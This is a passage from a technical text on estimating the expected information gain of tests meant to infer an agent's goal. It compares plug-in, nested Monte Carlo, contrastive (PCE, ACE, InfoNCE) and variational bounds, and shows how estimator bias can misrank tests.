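The plug-in estimate of the last section, for example, equals the score of a classifier that learns its probabilities from the outcome counts and is then scored on the same rollouts. With five rollouts per goal, it averages 0.213 nats for the moved coin, which is above the EIG of 0.1325. Adding one imaginary rollout to each count makes the classifier's probabilities less extreme, but it still averages 0.171 nats on its training rollouts. On new rollouts, the same classifier averages 0.097 nats, which is below the EIG, as a lower bound should be.

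A large network can do much worse by memorizing which goal produced each rollout. Its score then approaches the entropy of the prior even in a level where every goal leads to the same behaviour, just as the plug-in estimate does when no two rollouts are alike. *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* (2022) notes that cross-entropy training can easily produce severely overfitted models unless other measures prevent it.

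The evaluator should therefore keep some rollouts out of training and use them only for the final score. For the same reason, she needs a third set of rollouts if she tries several classifiers or adjusts their confidence.

A held-out score is a lower bound on the EIG only on average, so a single score can exceed the EIG by chance. For the moved coin, the score's standard error with 100 held-out rollouts is 0.048 nats for the 75% classifier and 0.095 nats for the overconfident one.

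### Speed and accuracy

Foster and colleagues divide the error into three parts. The first is sampling noise, which falls as the inverse square root of the number of evaluation samples. The second is the error from unfinished training, which under their assumptions falls as the inverse square root of the number of training steps. The third is the gap that would remain even with the best q in the chosen family of functions, and more computation can't remove it unless the evaluator also enlarges the family.

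The evaluator does the fitting and evaluation one after the other, so the total computation is the sum of the two, whereas in NMC the computation grows with the product of the two loops' sizes. If training and evaluation grow together, the root mean squared error around the remaining gap falls as T^(−1/2) in the total computation T, compared with T^(−1/3) for NMC. The proof assumes that the training loss is strongly convex, which Foster and colleagues acknowledge may well be false in practice. If it is false, training can stop at a local optimum, which adds another fixed error.

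They compared the methods on four problems:

- In the A/B test, the experimenter divides ten participants between two groups.
- In the preference problem, she offers an agent a price to find the point at which it is indifferent.
- In the mixed-effects problem, she wants to learn what a population has in common, and individual differences are a nuisance.
- In the extrapolation problem, she observes a yes-or-no label in one place to predict a label somewhere she cannot test.

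Each method had 10 seconds of computation, or 60 seconds for mixed effects. The table gives the squared bias and then the variance, both calculated from five runs and averaged over designs. A dash means the method did not apply or a better version replaced it.

| Problem | Posterior | Marginal | VNMC | Marginal and likelihood | NMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test | 0.013, 0.007 | 0.075, 0.006 | 0.003, 0.003 | – | 4.70, 0.35 |
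| Preference | 0.043, 0.009 | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.004, 0.009 | – | 0.076, 0.084 |
| Mixed effects | 0.0023, 0.0029 | – | – | 0.0031, 0.0001 | – |
| Extrapolation | 0.00012, 0.00005 | – | – | 0.00001, 0.00002 | – |

In the A/B test, NMC was typically wrong by more than 2 nats. An even split of the participants has an EIG of about 4.5 nats, which requires many inner draws to estimate. Tests that distinguish a few goals carry much less information, so NMC would not fail as badly on them. In the preference problem, the squared bias of the posterior bound was more than half that of NMC, because the chosen variational family could not represent the true posterior. NMC applied to only two of the four problems, so only those two provide evidence that the new methods beat it.

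The extrapolation problem is the most similar to the moved coin. It has two hypotheses and two outcomes, and the fitted posterior is a classifier with one number for each outcome. The bias of the posterior bound on this problem was only about 0.01 nats.

Foster and colleagues also used the marginal bound to learn a simulated agent's utility function. At each step the agent compared two baskets of three goods and marked on a slider how strongly it preferred one of them. Over ten runs with equal computing time, baskets chosen with the marginal bound led to the true utility function faster than those chosen with NMC, and random baskets gave almost no information about it. NMC did worst at the start, when the prior was still wide. The agent answered exactly as the model assumed, so the experiment tested the estimates but not the assumed policy.

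### One model for many tests

A fitted model can generalize across outcomes, so training a classifier on one rollout that ends at the coin also improves its predictions for similar rollouts. It can generalize across tests too if the evaluator gives it a description of the level along with the rollout. In the earlier example of 10 goals and 200 tests, a separate classifier for each test would have only 500 rollouts for both training and scoring, while a joint classifier could use all 100,000. *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2022) applies this idea to the posterior bound and to VNMC.

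A single classifier used for all tests may fit some better than others. The posterior bound for a test is its EIG minus a gap that grows as the classifier's fit worsens, so an informative test with an unusual layout can score below a less informative one that the classifier fits well. Separate classifiers can have the same problem if their shared family of functions suits some tests better than others.

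In an example from epidemiology, Foster and colleagues chose two times at which to count the infected people in a population of ten, to learn the infection rate. They eliminated nearly all sampling error, so the remaining error came almost entirely from the choice of variational family. A well-matched family gave errors of about 0.001 on a scale where the best pair of times scores 1. A truncated normal distribution was clearly less accurate but still led to a pair of times with a high EIG.

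The way the evaluator fits q also affects the EIG estimate. Ordinary variational inference minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, KL( q ‖ p ). Foster and colleagues tried this with a normal q and a true posterior that had two peaks. As the peaks moved apart, q suddenly went from covering both peaks to covering only one at a separation of about 3.18, and the term that enters the EIG estimate jumped too. Two nearly identical tests could therefore receive quite different scores. Fitting q by maximizing the posterior bound avoids the jump.

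Variational nested Monte Carlo (VNMC) is usually used to address the objection, because drawing more inner samples narrows the gap between the bound and the true expected information gain for every test, even when the variational approximation fits poorly. But the evaluator must be able to compute outcome probabilities, and once further training stops helping, the error falls only at the slow rate of ordinary nested Monte Carlo (NMC).

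A poor q can also make the inner draws little better than draws from the prior. If the evaluator uses the 90% classifier to propose goals for the moved coin, ten inner draws leave a bias of 0.012 nats, compared with 0.013 for plain NMC. The classifier proposes the less likely goal too rarely, and that goal gets a large weight when it appears. With the 75% classifier, the bias is about 0.0002 nats.

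The same classifier thus gives both a lower and an upper bound on the EIG. For the moved coin, the bounds are 0.038 and 0.145 nats with the 90% classifier, and 0.131 and 0.133 nats with the 75% classifier. A wide interval means the model needs more training or more inner draws for that test. An evaluator who can only sample outcomes does not have this upper bound, but she can train separate classifiers on fresh rollouts for the few tests near the top of her list. A related method, *adaptive contrastive estimation*, uses a fitted q in a lower bound that also tightens with more draws.

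### Dividing rollouts between fitting and evaluation

Each rollout used for evaluation is unavailable for fitting. In *Expected information gain estimation via density approximations*, Li, Baptista and Marzouk (2024) derive the best division of T samples into n_fit for fitting and n_eval for evaluation. They assume that the approximating family contains the true distribution and that the fit behaves well in large samples. The bias is then of order 1/n_fit and the variance of order 1/n_eval + 1/n_fit². Since the squared bias falls much faster than the variance from evaluation, most of a large budget should go to evaluation. The best ratio n_eval / n_fit grows as T^(1/3), and the mean squared error falls as 1/T, compared with T^(−2/3) for NMC.

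They checked this on a linear model with 20 unknowns and ten measurements, using 100 repetitions. The error fell at the predicted rate when the ratio grew as T^(1/3), and much more slowly when the ratio grew as T^(3/4). Multilevel Monte Carlo converged faster than NMC but had a larger error than the fitted estimates at every budget they tried. The model was favourable to fitting because all its distributions were normal and the family contained them exactly.

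The constants matter as much as the rates. For a model with p fitted parameters, standard large-sample theory puts the average gap at about p / (2 n_fit), the same rule that gave (S − 1)/(2n) for counted outcomes. The mean squared error is then approximately

MSE ≈ V / n_eval + p(p + 2) / (4 n_fit²)

where V is again the variance of the log ratio, 0.228 for the moved coin. A classifier for that test has two parameters, one for each outcome. The best share for fitting is about 40% of 100 rollouts, 11% of 10,000 and 3% of a million. With 100 parameters and the same V, it would be about 65% of 10,000. An evaluator who trains a neural network on a modest number of rollouts is therefore far from the regime in which evaluation takes nearly everything.

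Foster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. With a budget of 5,000 in the A/B test, the error was lowest when fitting took 50% to 90% of it. They counted training steps rather than samples, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the ones above.

*Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (Li, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed number of parameters made in Li et al. (2024). It fits both the marginal and the conditional distribution with transport maps. A transport map stretches and squeezes the data until they follow a simple known distribution, and the amount of stretching at each point gives the density there. In a triangular map, each variable's transformation depends only on that variable and the ones before it, so the map gives conditional densities directly.

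Li first proves a guarantee that holds for any fitting method. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

R · √( 2 ln(6/δ) / n_eval ) + ε_marginal + ε_conditional

The last two terms are upper bounds on the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two fitted distributions. Each bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ/3. R can be half the range of the fitted log ratio. The goal may have any distribution, including one over a list of goals. The guarantee is conservative. For the moved coin, with 1,000 evaluation rollouts and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.061 nats, about four times the actual standard error.

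For transport maps, the slower of the two divergences falls as n_fit^(−a), with a = 2α / (2α + d), where d is the total number of dimensions of the unknown and the outcome, and α measures how smooth the conditional density is. The theory requires α to exceed d/2. Li's error bound is smallest when n_fit grows as T^(2/(2a + 1)). This approaches the earlier paper's T^(2/3) for very smooth densities, but fitting takes a larger share when the density is rougher or there are more dimensions. A smaller n_fit, growing as T^(1/(2a)), still gives a mean squared error of order 1/T.

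Li tested this on one artificial distribution of two numbers between 0 and 1, with α = 2 and therefore a = 2/3. Over 30 training sets at each size, the divergences fell at the predicted rates. When the densities were fitted to n_fit = 5,000 samples and then held fixed, more evaluation samples reduced the error only to a floor set by the fit. Li then compared the two divisions at nine budgets from 2,000 to a million samples. At the smallest budget, both used 1,000 samples for fitting. At the largest, the division whose fitting set grows as T^(6/7) used about 206,000, and the one whose fitting set grows as T^(3/4) used about 106,000. The first had the lower error, and its advantage grew with the budget.

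The example differs greatly from choosing tests of an agent. The two numbers share only about 0.002 nats of information, and rollouts have many more than two dimensions, where the theory predicts much worse performance. The starting point of 1,000 was also a choice, since the theory gives how fast n_fit should grow but not how large it should be. Li discloses that generative AI helped develop the mathematical claims and proofs. The agreement between the measured and predicted rates gives them some independent support.

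An evaluator can avoid much of the dilemma by cross-fitting. She divides the rollouts into ten parts, trains the classifier on nine and scores it on the tenth, then repeats this until she has scored on each part once. The average score is still a lower bound in expectation, because she never scores a classifier on rollouts used to train it. She uses every rollout for scoring and 90% of them to train each classifier, but she has to train ten classifiers. If rollouts are slow and classifiers are quick to train, this is probably better than any single split.

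## Contrastive bounds

Nested Monte Carlo (NMC) does worst when none of the inner goals could have produced the rollout. But the evaluator always knows one goal that could have, because she simulated the rollout from it. A *contrastive bound* includes that goal in the average, along with other goals drawn for comparison. This keeps the estimate finite and makes it a lower bound on the expected information gain (EIG) instead of an upper bound.

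Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, call the simplest version *prior contrastive estimation* (PCE). For each outer sample, the evaluator draws a goal g_0 from the prior, simulates an outcome y from its policy, and draws L contrasting goals, g_1 to g_L, from the prior. The bound is

EIG(t) ≥ E[ log p(y | g_0, t) − log( (1/(L+1)) Σ_l p(y | g_l, t) ) ]

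where the sum runs from l = 0 to L. In NMC it would start at l = 1, and the evaluator would divide by L.

### Why PCE is a lower bound

Suppose the evaluator puts g_0 at a random position in a list with the L contrasting goals. She then shows a colleague the list and the outcome, and asks which position holds the goal that produced the outcome.

1. Before seeing the outcome, the colleague gives each position a probability of 1/(L+1). Afterwards, by Bayes' rule, the probability of the correct position is p(y | g_0, t) divided by the sum of p(y | g_l, t) over the line-up. The PCE term is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. Its average is therefore the information that the outcome gives about the position, for someone who already knows the line-up.
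2. The outcome depends on the line-up and the position only through the goal that produced it. The information it gives about the line-up and the position together is therefore the information it gives about that goal, which is the EIG.
3. By the chain rule, this total is the information about the line-up plus the information about the position once the line-up is known. The first part cannot be negative, so the second part, PCE, cannot exceed the EIG.

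The gap is the information the outcome gives about which goals are in the line-up. For example, if the agent takes the coin, the line-up is more likely to contain a coin-seeking goal, and PCE does not count this information. One outcome gives less information about a longer line-up, and Foster and colleagues prove that the gap never grows as L increases.

For the moved coin with L = 1, PCE is exactly half the EIG, or 0.066 nats. Half the time the contrasting goal is the same as the generating goal, so the outcome cannot help the colleague choose between them. The rest of the time the line-up contains both goals, as the prior does, so the average contribution is the full EIG.

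The proof also covers estimates that reuse one sample of goals. If the evaluator draws N independent goals, simulates a rollout from each, and averages each rollout's probability over all N goals, each goal serves as a contrast for the others. The estimate then has the same expected value as PCE with L = N − 1. Bajgar and colleagues compute the marginal this way, so with independent draws their estimate is too low on average. Rainforth and colleagues' formula for tests with few possible outcomes also gives an estimate that is too low on average when its goals are sampled from the prior.

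### The ceiling

The sum includes the outcome's probability under the generating goal, so that probability cannot exceed the sum. Each PCE term is therefore at most ln(L+1), and so is their average. Each term is also finite, because the outcome has positive probability under the generating goal.

When a test distinguishes two equally likely deterministic goals that never act alike, NMC has an infinite expected value. For the same test, PCE with L = 5 averages 0.60 nats, compared with an EIG of 0.69. But PCE cannot exceed log(L + 1), so it far underestimates the EIG of a very informative test.

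With 64 equally likely goals, a test that leads to a different outcome for every goal has an EIG of ln 64 = 4.16 nats. A test that sorts the goals into 16 groups of four, with one outcome per group, has an EIG of ln 16 = 2.77 nats. In both tests, the inner average depends only on k, the number of the L contrasts that would have produced the same outcome, and the PCE term is ln(L+1) − ln(1+k).

With L = 7, k is zero in about 90% of samples for the first test and 64% for the second. Averaging over k gives the following scores.

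| Test | EIG (nats) | PCE, L = 7 | PCE, L = 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates all 64 goals | 4.16 | 2.01 | 3.59 |
| Separates 16 groups | 2.77 | 1.80 | 2.65 |
| Difference | 1.39 | 0.21 | 0.94 |

Picking one position out of eight gives at most ln 8 = 2.08 nats, and both tests score close to that limit. The better test still scores higher here, but PCE can reverse the order for other pairs of tests. At L = 63 the limit equals the first test's EIG, but the score is still 0.57 nats too low because some contrasts repeat the generating goal.

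### Pairing PCE with nested Monte Carlo

The evaluator can compute an upper and a lower bound from the same draws. Leaving g_0 out of the average gives the upper bound, NMC, and including it gives the lower bound, PCE.

As shown earlier, NMC overestimates the EIG by about C/(2L). C is the average variance of the ratio p(y | g, t) / p(y | t), which has a mean of 1 over goals drawn from the prior.

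PCE adds one more ratio, for the generating goal. Its mean is 1 + C, because outcomes tend to be more probable under the goal that produced them. As one of L + 1 terms, it raises the average by C/(L+1). The logarithm of the average is therefore too high by about C/(L+1) − C/(2L) ≈ C/(2L), which puts PCE about C/(2L) below the EIG. The errors of the two bounds cancel in their midpoint, leaving an error of order 1/L². For the moved coin, with a true EIG of 0.1325 nats, the exact expected values are as follows.

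| L | PCE | NMC | Midpoint | Error of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0663 | 0.2792 | 0.1727 | 0.0402 |
| 4 | 0.1066 | 0.1672 | 0.1369 | 0.0044 |
| 10 | 0.1209 | 0.1456 | 0.1333 | 0.0008 |
| 100 | 0.1313 | 0.1338 | 0.1325 | 0.00001 |

Taking the midpoint lets the evaluator use fewer inner samples per rollout and more rollouts, but it does not reduce the noise from a given number of rollouts. With 10,000 inner samples, the best split for the midpoint is about 2,500 rollouts with four inner samples each, which gives a root mean squared error of 0.011 nats, compared with 0.021 for the best split with NMC alone.

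The cancellation works only when L is much larger than C and the inner average is rarely close to zero. The 64-goal test has C = 63, so with L = 7 the formula gives a gap of 4.5 nats, which is more than the whole EIG. The NMC bound is infinite there, and so is the midpoint. In the earlier example of two nearly deterministic policies, the EIG is 0.685 nats and NMC with five inner draws averages 0.94. PCE averages 0.59, so the midpoint is 0.77, which is still more than the evaluator's initial uncertainty.

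*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) proves that both bounds approach the EIG at a rate of 1/L if the ratio of p(y | g, t) to p(y | t) always lies between two positive constants. The lower constant doesn't exist if some outcome is possible under one goal but impossible under another. PCE's gap is at most C/(L+1) for every L, whether or not the lower constant exists. For the moved coin with ten contrasts, this limit is 0.023 nats, about twice the actual gap.

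### Contrasts from a fitted posterior

*Adaptive contrastive estimation* (ACE) adds importance sampling to PCE by drawing the contrasts from a fitted posterior q(g | y):

EIG(t) ≥ E[ log p(y | g_0, t) − log( (1/(L+1)) Σ_l p(g_l) · p(y | g_l, t) / q(g_l | y) ) ]

ACE is the same as PCE when q is the prior. When L = 0, ACE has no contrasts and reduces to the posterior bound. The gap between ACE and the true expected information gain closes as either q approaches the true posterior or L grows. Foster and colleagues show that this gap is at most (R − 1)/(L + 1), where R is the average of p(g | y, t) / q(g | y) over goals and the outcomes they produce.

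The weights also raise the maximum value of an ACE term to ln(L+1) + log( q(g_0 | y) / p(g_0) ), so scores can be much higher when the fitted posterior q gives the generating goal a high probability. In the test that separates all 64 goals, suppose q gives the correct goal a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other goals. The posterior bound is then 4.05 nats, and ACE with seven contrasts is 4.15, compared with 2.01 for PCE.

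A poor q makes ACE no better than PCE. For the moved coin, the overconfident 90% classifier gives a posterior bound of 0.038 nats. ACE raises this to 0.121 nats with ten contrasts, but PCE gives the same value without any fitting.

ACE, a lower bound, can be paired with variational nested Monte Carlo, the upper bound that draws its inner goals from the same q. If the lower bound for one test is above the upper bound for another, the first test has the higher EIG. Each bound holds only on average, so the evaluator needs enough rollouts to estimate both precisely.

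### Learned scores

PCE and ACE require the probability of the outcome under each goal. When the evaluator can only sample outcomes, she can train a function f(g, y) that gives a high score to a goal and an outcome that belong together. She simulates K pairs and uses the goals of the other pairs as contrasts:

EIG(t) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σ_k log( f(g_k, y_k) / ( (1/K) Σ_l f(g_l, y_k) ) ) ]

This is the InfoNCE bound, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 to train neural networks to represent data. The score must be positive but does not have to be a probability.

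A wrong score still gives a lower bound, by the line-up argument. Dividing f(g_k, y_k) by the sum of the scores gives a probability that position k produced the outcome. If the colleague uses these probabilities instead of the correct ones, the average logarithm cannot increase. InfoNCE therefore never exceeds PCE with L = K − 1, and it is at most ln K. It equals PCE if f equals p(y | g, t) times a factor that may depend on the outcome but not on the goal.

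As with a classifier, the guarantee requires new rollouts, and hidden reasoning does not call for a second inner loop.

For a short list of goals, the classifier from the previous section is the better choice because it compares all of them at once. A learned score is more useful when each goal has a description that a network can take as input, such as a sentence or a set of penalties. The network can then score goals that it wasn't trained on.

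### Searching for a design

Foster and colleagues developed these bounds for experiments whose designs are sets of numbers, such as times or prices. The experimenter can improve such a design by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the score. She can adjust the design and q together to raise a lower bound, whereas with an upper bound she would have to adjust q to lower it and the design to raise it.

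They compared this with Bayesian optimization, which estimates the EIG separately for each design it tries and uses the results to choose the next one. The table gives the EIG of the final designs in nats, or a lower and an upper bound where the exact value could not be computed.

| Problem | ACE | PCE | Posterior bound | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two times to count infections | 0.9830 | 0.9822 | 0.9822 | 0.9732 (Bayesian optimization with NMC) |
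| Regression, 400 numbers to choose | 16.1 to 20.7 | 16.6 to 21.5 | 16.4 to 21.1 | 7.3 to 9.6 (Bayesian optimization) |
| Choosing 100 compounds for a drug test | 1.0835 to 1.0852 | 1.0825 to 1.0839 | 1.0780 to 1.0794 | 1.0191 to 1.0227 (experts) |

In the drug problem, the bounds show that all three methods beat the experts. The intervals for ACE and PCE overlap, so the bounds do not show whether ACE beat PCE.

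In the infection problem, much of the improvement came from summing over all 66 possible outcomes instead of sampling them. Without the sum, PCE reached only 0.9710 and the posterior bound 0.9322, both below Bayesian optimization.

The regression result shows that PCE can guide a search to better designs even when its ceiling is far below their EIG. PCE used ten contrasts during the search, so its score could not exceed ln 11 = 2.40 nats, yet the designs it found had an EIG of at least 16 nats. Scores this far below the EIG are useless as estimates of it, and Foster and colleagues evaluated the final designs with ACE and 2,500 contrasts.

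PCE did worse in a fourth problem, dividing an advertising budget among regions. It performed well with a few regions but fell behind as the number of regions grew, because draws from the prior became less efficient. In a fifth problem, a series of 20 questions about a person's preferences, it did about as well as ACE. Foster and colleagues suggest that each answer late in the series changes the posterior only slightly, so current beliefs are already a good source of contrasts. An evaluator who has narrowed down an agent's possible goals may also find that current beliefs provide good contrasts.

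### Sequences of tests

*Deep Adaptive Design* extends PCE to a series of experiments. The outcome y becomes the full history of designs and results, and its probability under a goal is the product of the probabilities of the individual results. As with the steps of a rollout, the experimenter multiplies these probabilities before averaging over goals. Foster and colleagues maximize this sequential PCE to train a network that chooses each design based on the history so far, then evaluate the network with sequential versions of PCE and NMC.

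In one problem, the network takes 30 measurements to locate two hidden signal sources. The competing methods choose measurements at random, fix all 30 in advance, or optimize each one separately during the experiment.

| Method | Lower bound (nats) | Upper bound (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.30 | 8.32 | 0.02 |
| Fixed in advance | 8.84 | 8.91 | 0.08 |
| Optimized one at a time | 8.78 | 9.06 | 0.29 |
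| Trained network | 10.93 | 12.38 | 1.46 |

The network clearly learned more than the others. The intervals of the second and third methods overlap, so the bounds leave their order open.

Foster and colleagues trained with 2,000 contrasts, which sets a ceiling of 7.6 nats, below the EIG of every method in the table. The final evaluation used 500,000 contrasts, which raises the ceiling to 13.1 nats. The interval for the network is still almost 1.5 nats wide, because the number of contrasts needed grows at least exponentially with the EIG.

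Intervals are much narrower when there is less to learn. For a series of 20 questions about delayed payments, using the same kind of model as Rainforth and colleagues, 5,000 contrasts were enough to place the network's EIG between 5.02 and 5.12 nats. A method that optimized each question separately had an EIG between 4.45 and 4.54 nats.

The approach assumes that test results are independent given the agent's goal. An agent that remembers earlier tests would violate this assumption. The original method also requires test designs that vary continuously, so it can't be used to choose from a list of separate levels.

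*Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) adapts sequential PCE to choices with two options. To find out which of many factors affect a product, an experimenter sets each factor high or low in every trial. The unknown is the pattern of active and inactive factors, so the hypotheses are discrete, like goals on a list. The effect sizes and noise level are nuisance parameters. Because the model is linear with normal noise, Lejeune Herman and colleagues can integrate over these parameters exactly. PCE then has to compare only patterns and needs no second inner loop.

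They simulated three published screening problems and measured how well each method recovered the active factors, using an F1 score that is 1 if a method finds all the active factors and no others. With 15 factors and eight trials, the adaptive method scored 0.45, slightly ahead of every alternative. With only four trials, it scored 0.16, while a simple method that prunes unpromising factors in stages scored 0.29. With ten or more trials, it was no better than a fixed design trained with the same PCE objective. With 26 factors and 16 trials, it scored 0.49 and the fixed design 0.45. Because the two share an objective, comparing them mainly measures the value of adapting to earlier results.

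When trained only to maximize PCE, the network tended to choose the same experiment repeatedly, so Lejeune Herman and colleagues added a penalty to prevent this. Repeating an experiment does add information when results are noisy, contrary to their argument that it adds none because the results are independent given the unknowns. For instance, a second run of the moved coin adds about 0.10 nats to the first run's 0.1325.

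### A limit on guaranteed lower bounds

PCE's ceiling depends on the number of contrasts. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a similar limit applies to any method that works from samples alone.

Suppose a procedure uses N pairs of a goal and an outcome to compute a lower bound on the mutual information between them, and the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99% whatever the distribution of the pairs. Then for N of at least 50, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%, however large the true information is. For 1,000 pairs this limit is 18.8 nats, and doubling the number of pairs raises it by only 1.4 nats.

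A second theorem has a simpler proof. Let P be the distribution of goals paired with their own outcomes, and Q the distribution of goals paired with outcomes at random. The EIG is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q. Suppose the evaluator knows P exactly but has only N samples from Q. Suppose also that Q is replaced with a mixture that draws from P with probability 1/N and from Q otherwise. The mixture gives every pair at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the divergence of P from the mixture is at most ln N.

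N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from P, in which case they look exactly like draws from Q. A procedure that reports more than ln N on samples from Q would therefore do so at least a quarter as often on samples from the mixture, where the number would be wrong. If the procedure may be wrong at most 1% of the time, it can report more than ln N on samples from Q at most 4% of the time. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same ln N limit for an evaluator who has N samples from each distribution and knows neither distribution.

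PCE has a weaker guarantee than these theorems require, because it is a lower bound only on average. Its ceiling nevertheless has a similar cause. A few draws from the prior may miss a goal that often produces an outcome, so they cannot show that the outcome is extremely rare under other goals.

The limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. McAllester and Stratos note that further assumptions may avoid it, and a known prior is one such assumption. Suppose the goal is one of a trillion equally likely codes, so the prior's entropy is 27.6 nats. A classifier gives the correct code a probability of 90% in each of 1,000 new rollouts, and it never gives any code a probability below 10⁻¹⁴. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a lower bound on the EIG of about 26 nats with 99% confidence, well over the first theorem's limit of 18.8 nats. This is possible because the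 evaluator knows the prior's entropy and has to estimate only the classifier's cross-entropy.

When the entropy is unknown, McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating two cross-entropies and subtracting one from the other. This is the earlier estimate that fits both the marginal and the likelihood.

### Short lists of goals

For ten equally likely goals, the EIG cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats. At 50 samples, the first theorem's limit is already 12.8 nats, and the stricter limit of ln N is 3.9 nats. Both are above 2.30 nats, so neither prevents the evaluator from guaranteeing a bound close to the full EIG, although noise may still prevent it.

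PCE's ceiling is just as easy to avoid if the policies supply outcome probabilities. The evaluator can use each of the other nine goals once as a contrast, which makes the inner average equal to the exact marginal and removes the error. This takes ten probability calculations per rollout, the same number as PCE with nine random contrasts. For a test that separates all ten goals, PCE with random contrasts averages 1.77 nats instead of 2.30, because the random draws repeat some goals and miss others.

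Random contrasts are worth using when the space of goals is continuous or the list is too long to sum in full.

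## How estimation error changes the ranking of tests

To choose a test, an evaluator only needs to know that no other test on her list has a higher expected information gain (EIG). A large estimation error can therefore leave her choice unchanged, while a small one can lead her to choose a worse test.

1. The choice depends only on the order of the scores.
2. An error that adds the same amount to every score leaves the order intact. So does an error that halves every score.
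3. The biases of the estimates described so far differ from test to test, and they do not always rise and fall with the EIG.
4. A worse test can therefore have the higher expected score, and more outer samples will not correct the order.

Suppose test a has a higher EIG than test b. With unlimited outer samples, the evaluator will still rank b first if

bias(b) − bias(a) > EIG(a) − EIG(b)

A large estimation error can leave the ranking of tests unchanged. With two equally likely goals, prior contrastive estimation (PCE) with a single contrast gives exactly half the EIG of every test, so it ranks them all correctly. (With three or more goals, the proportion varies between tests.) *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) reports a similar case from a drug study in which the experimenter chooses when to take blood samples.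 A lower bound based on a trained neural network settled far below the true EIG, yet it identified the same best design.

### What drives each bias

The biases of the main estimates have different causes, so they favour different tests.

| Estimate | What the bias depends on | Tests it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate | Outcome categories per rollout | Tests with many possible outcomes |
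| Nested Monte Carlo (NMC) | C, relative to the number of inner samples | Tests in which rare outcomes identify a few goals |
| PCE | C, with the opposite sign | Tests that divide the goals into a few large groups |
| Posterior bound | Fit of the classifier | Tests whose rollouts are easy to classify |
| Marginal bound | Fit of the outcome model | Tests whose pooled rollouts are hard to model |

C is the chi-squared divergence that measures how strongly outcomes depend on goals. Huan and colleagues note that the constants in the bias and variance of NMC depend on the design.

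With M inner samples, NMC overestimates a test's EIG by about C/(2M), and PCE with M contrasts underestimates it by about the same amount. If these approximations hold, NMC can reverse the ranking of two tests only when the worse test has the larger C, and PCE only when the better test does. C is at least e^EIG − 1, so better tests usually have the larger C. We should therefore expect NMC to exaggerate the differences between tests and PCE to shrink them.

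Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*. They choose from a finite list of designs and save computation by using the same sample of parameter values for the outer and inner loops. If the inner average includes the value that generated the outcome, the bias usually narrows the estimated gaps between designs. They leave that value out, which restores the upward bias of NMC and usually widens the gaps. This is sensible for their engineering models, whose outcomes include continuous noise. With nearly deterministic policies, however, leaving out the generating goal brings back the infinite estimates that PCE was meant to prevent.

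A variational bound can rank tests in the wrong order if the classifiers for some tests fit better than others. The overconfident classifier described earlier gives the moved-coin test an estimate of only 0.038 nats, so a test with a lower true EIG of 0.10 nats and a well-fitted classifier would rank above it.

### A useless test with a high score

Suppose the evaluator compares the moved-coin test with a test in which the agent goes through one of ten identical doors. Each door is equally likely under both goals, so the door test's EIG is zero. She runs each of the two policies ten times in each test and computes the plug-in estimates.

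| Test | EIG | First-order prediction of score | Exact average score | Exact average in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten doors | 0 | 0.225 nats | 0.273 nats | 0.39 |
| Moved coin | 0.1325 nats | 0.158 nats | 0.169 nats | 0.24 |

The useless test has the higher average score, and it scores higher than the coin test in about three comparisons out of four. Repeating the whole procedure a thousand times and averaging the scores would make the wrong order almost certain. Pooling the rollouts from all the repetitions before counting would correct the order, because the bias falls as the counts grow. The coin test has the higher average score once there are about 17 or more rollouts per goal.

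Subtracting the first-order bias also restores the correct order here. It lowers the door test's average by 0.225 nats to 0.048, and the coin test's by 0.025 to 0.144.

If the evaluator chooses the doors, she wastes a run of the real agent, and she will probably also use the same frequencies to update her beliefs. With ten rollouts per goal, there is a 45% chance that the door the agent picks appeared in the rollouts of one goal and never in those of the other. Applying Bayes' rule, she would then assign zero probability to one of the goals, even though the agent's choice gives no evidence against it.

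This mistake cannot occur with NMC or PCE, because when the probability of each outcome is the same under every goal, every log ratio is exactly zero, and so is the score.

### A good test with a low score

PCE can still put a good test behind a slightly worse one. Take 100 equally likely goals with deterministic policies, and two tests:

- In test C, 21 of the goals each lead to a behaviour of their own, and the other 79 all lead to the same behaviour.
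- In test D, the goals fall into groups of 33, 33 and 34, with one behaviour per group.

The EIG of test C is 0.21 × ln 100 + 0.79 × ln(100/79) = 1.153 nats. Test D has an EIG of 1.099 nats, so C is better by 0.055 nats.

With 31 contrasts, PCE averages 0.87 nats for C and 1.07 for D, so it ranks D higher even though C is the better test. Most of the information in C comes from the 21 unusual goals, each of which contributes ln 100 = 4.61 nats when it occurs. A PCE term cannot exceed ln 32 = 3.47 nats, so PCE underestimates these contributions. In D, every rollout contributes about 1.1 nats, well below that limit.

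We can estimate the number of contrasts, L, needed to restore the order from the first-order gap C/(2L). For deterministic policies, the constant C is the number of distinct behaviours minus one, which is 21 for test C and 2 for test D. The gaps differ by 19/(2L), which falls below 0.055 when L is about 173. Summing over the exact distribution of repeated goals shows that the scores cross at about 200 contrasts, where both tests score 1.09 nats. Computing the marginal exactly would take only 100 probability calculations per rollout.

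NMC with 31 inner samples would correctly rank C first, but only because its estimate for C is infinite. This happens because in 73% of the rollouts from an unusual goal, none of the inner draws matches that goal. If C singled out 19 goals instead of 21, its EIG would be 1.05 nats, less than D's, but NMC's estimate for C would still be infinite and NMC would wrongly rank it first.

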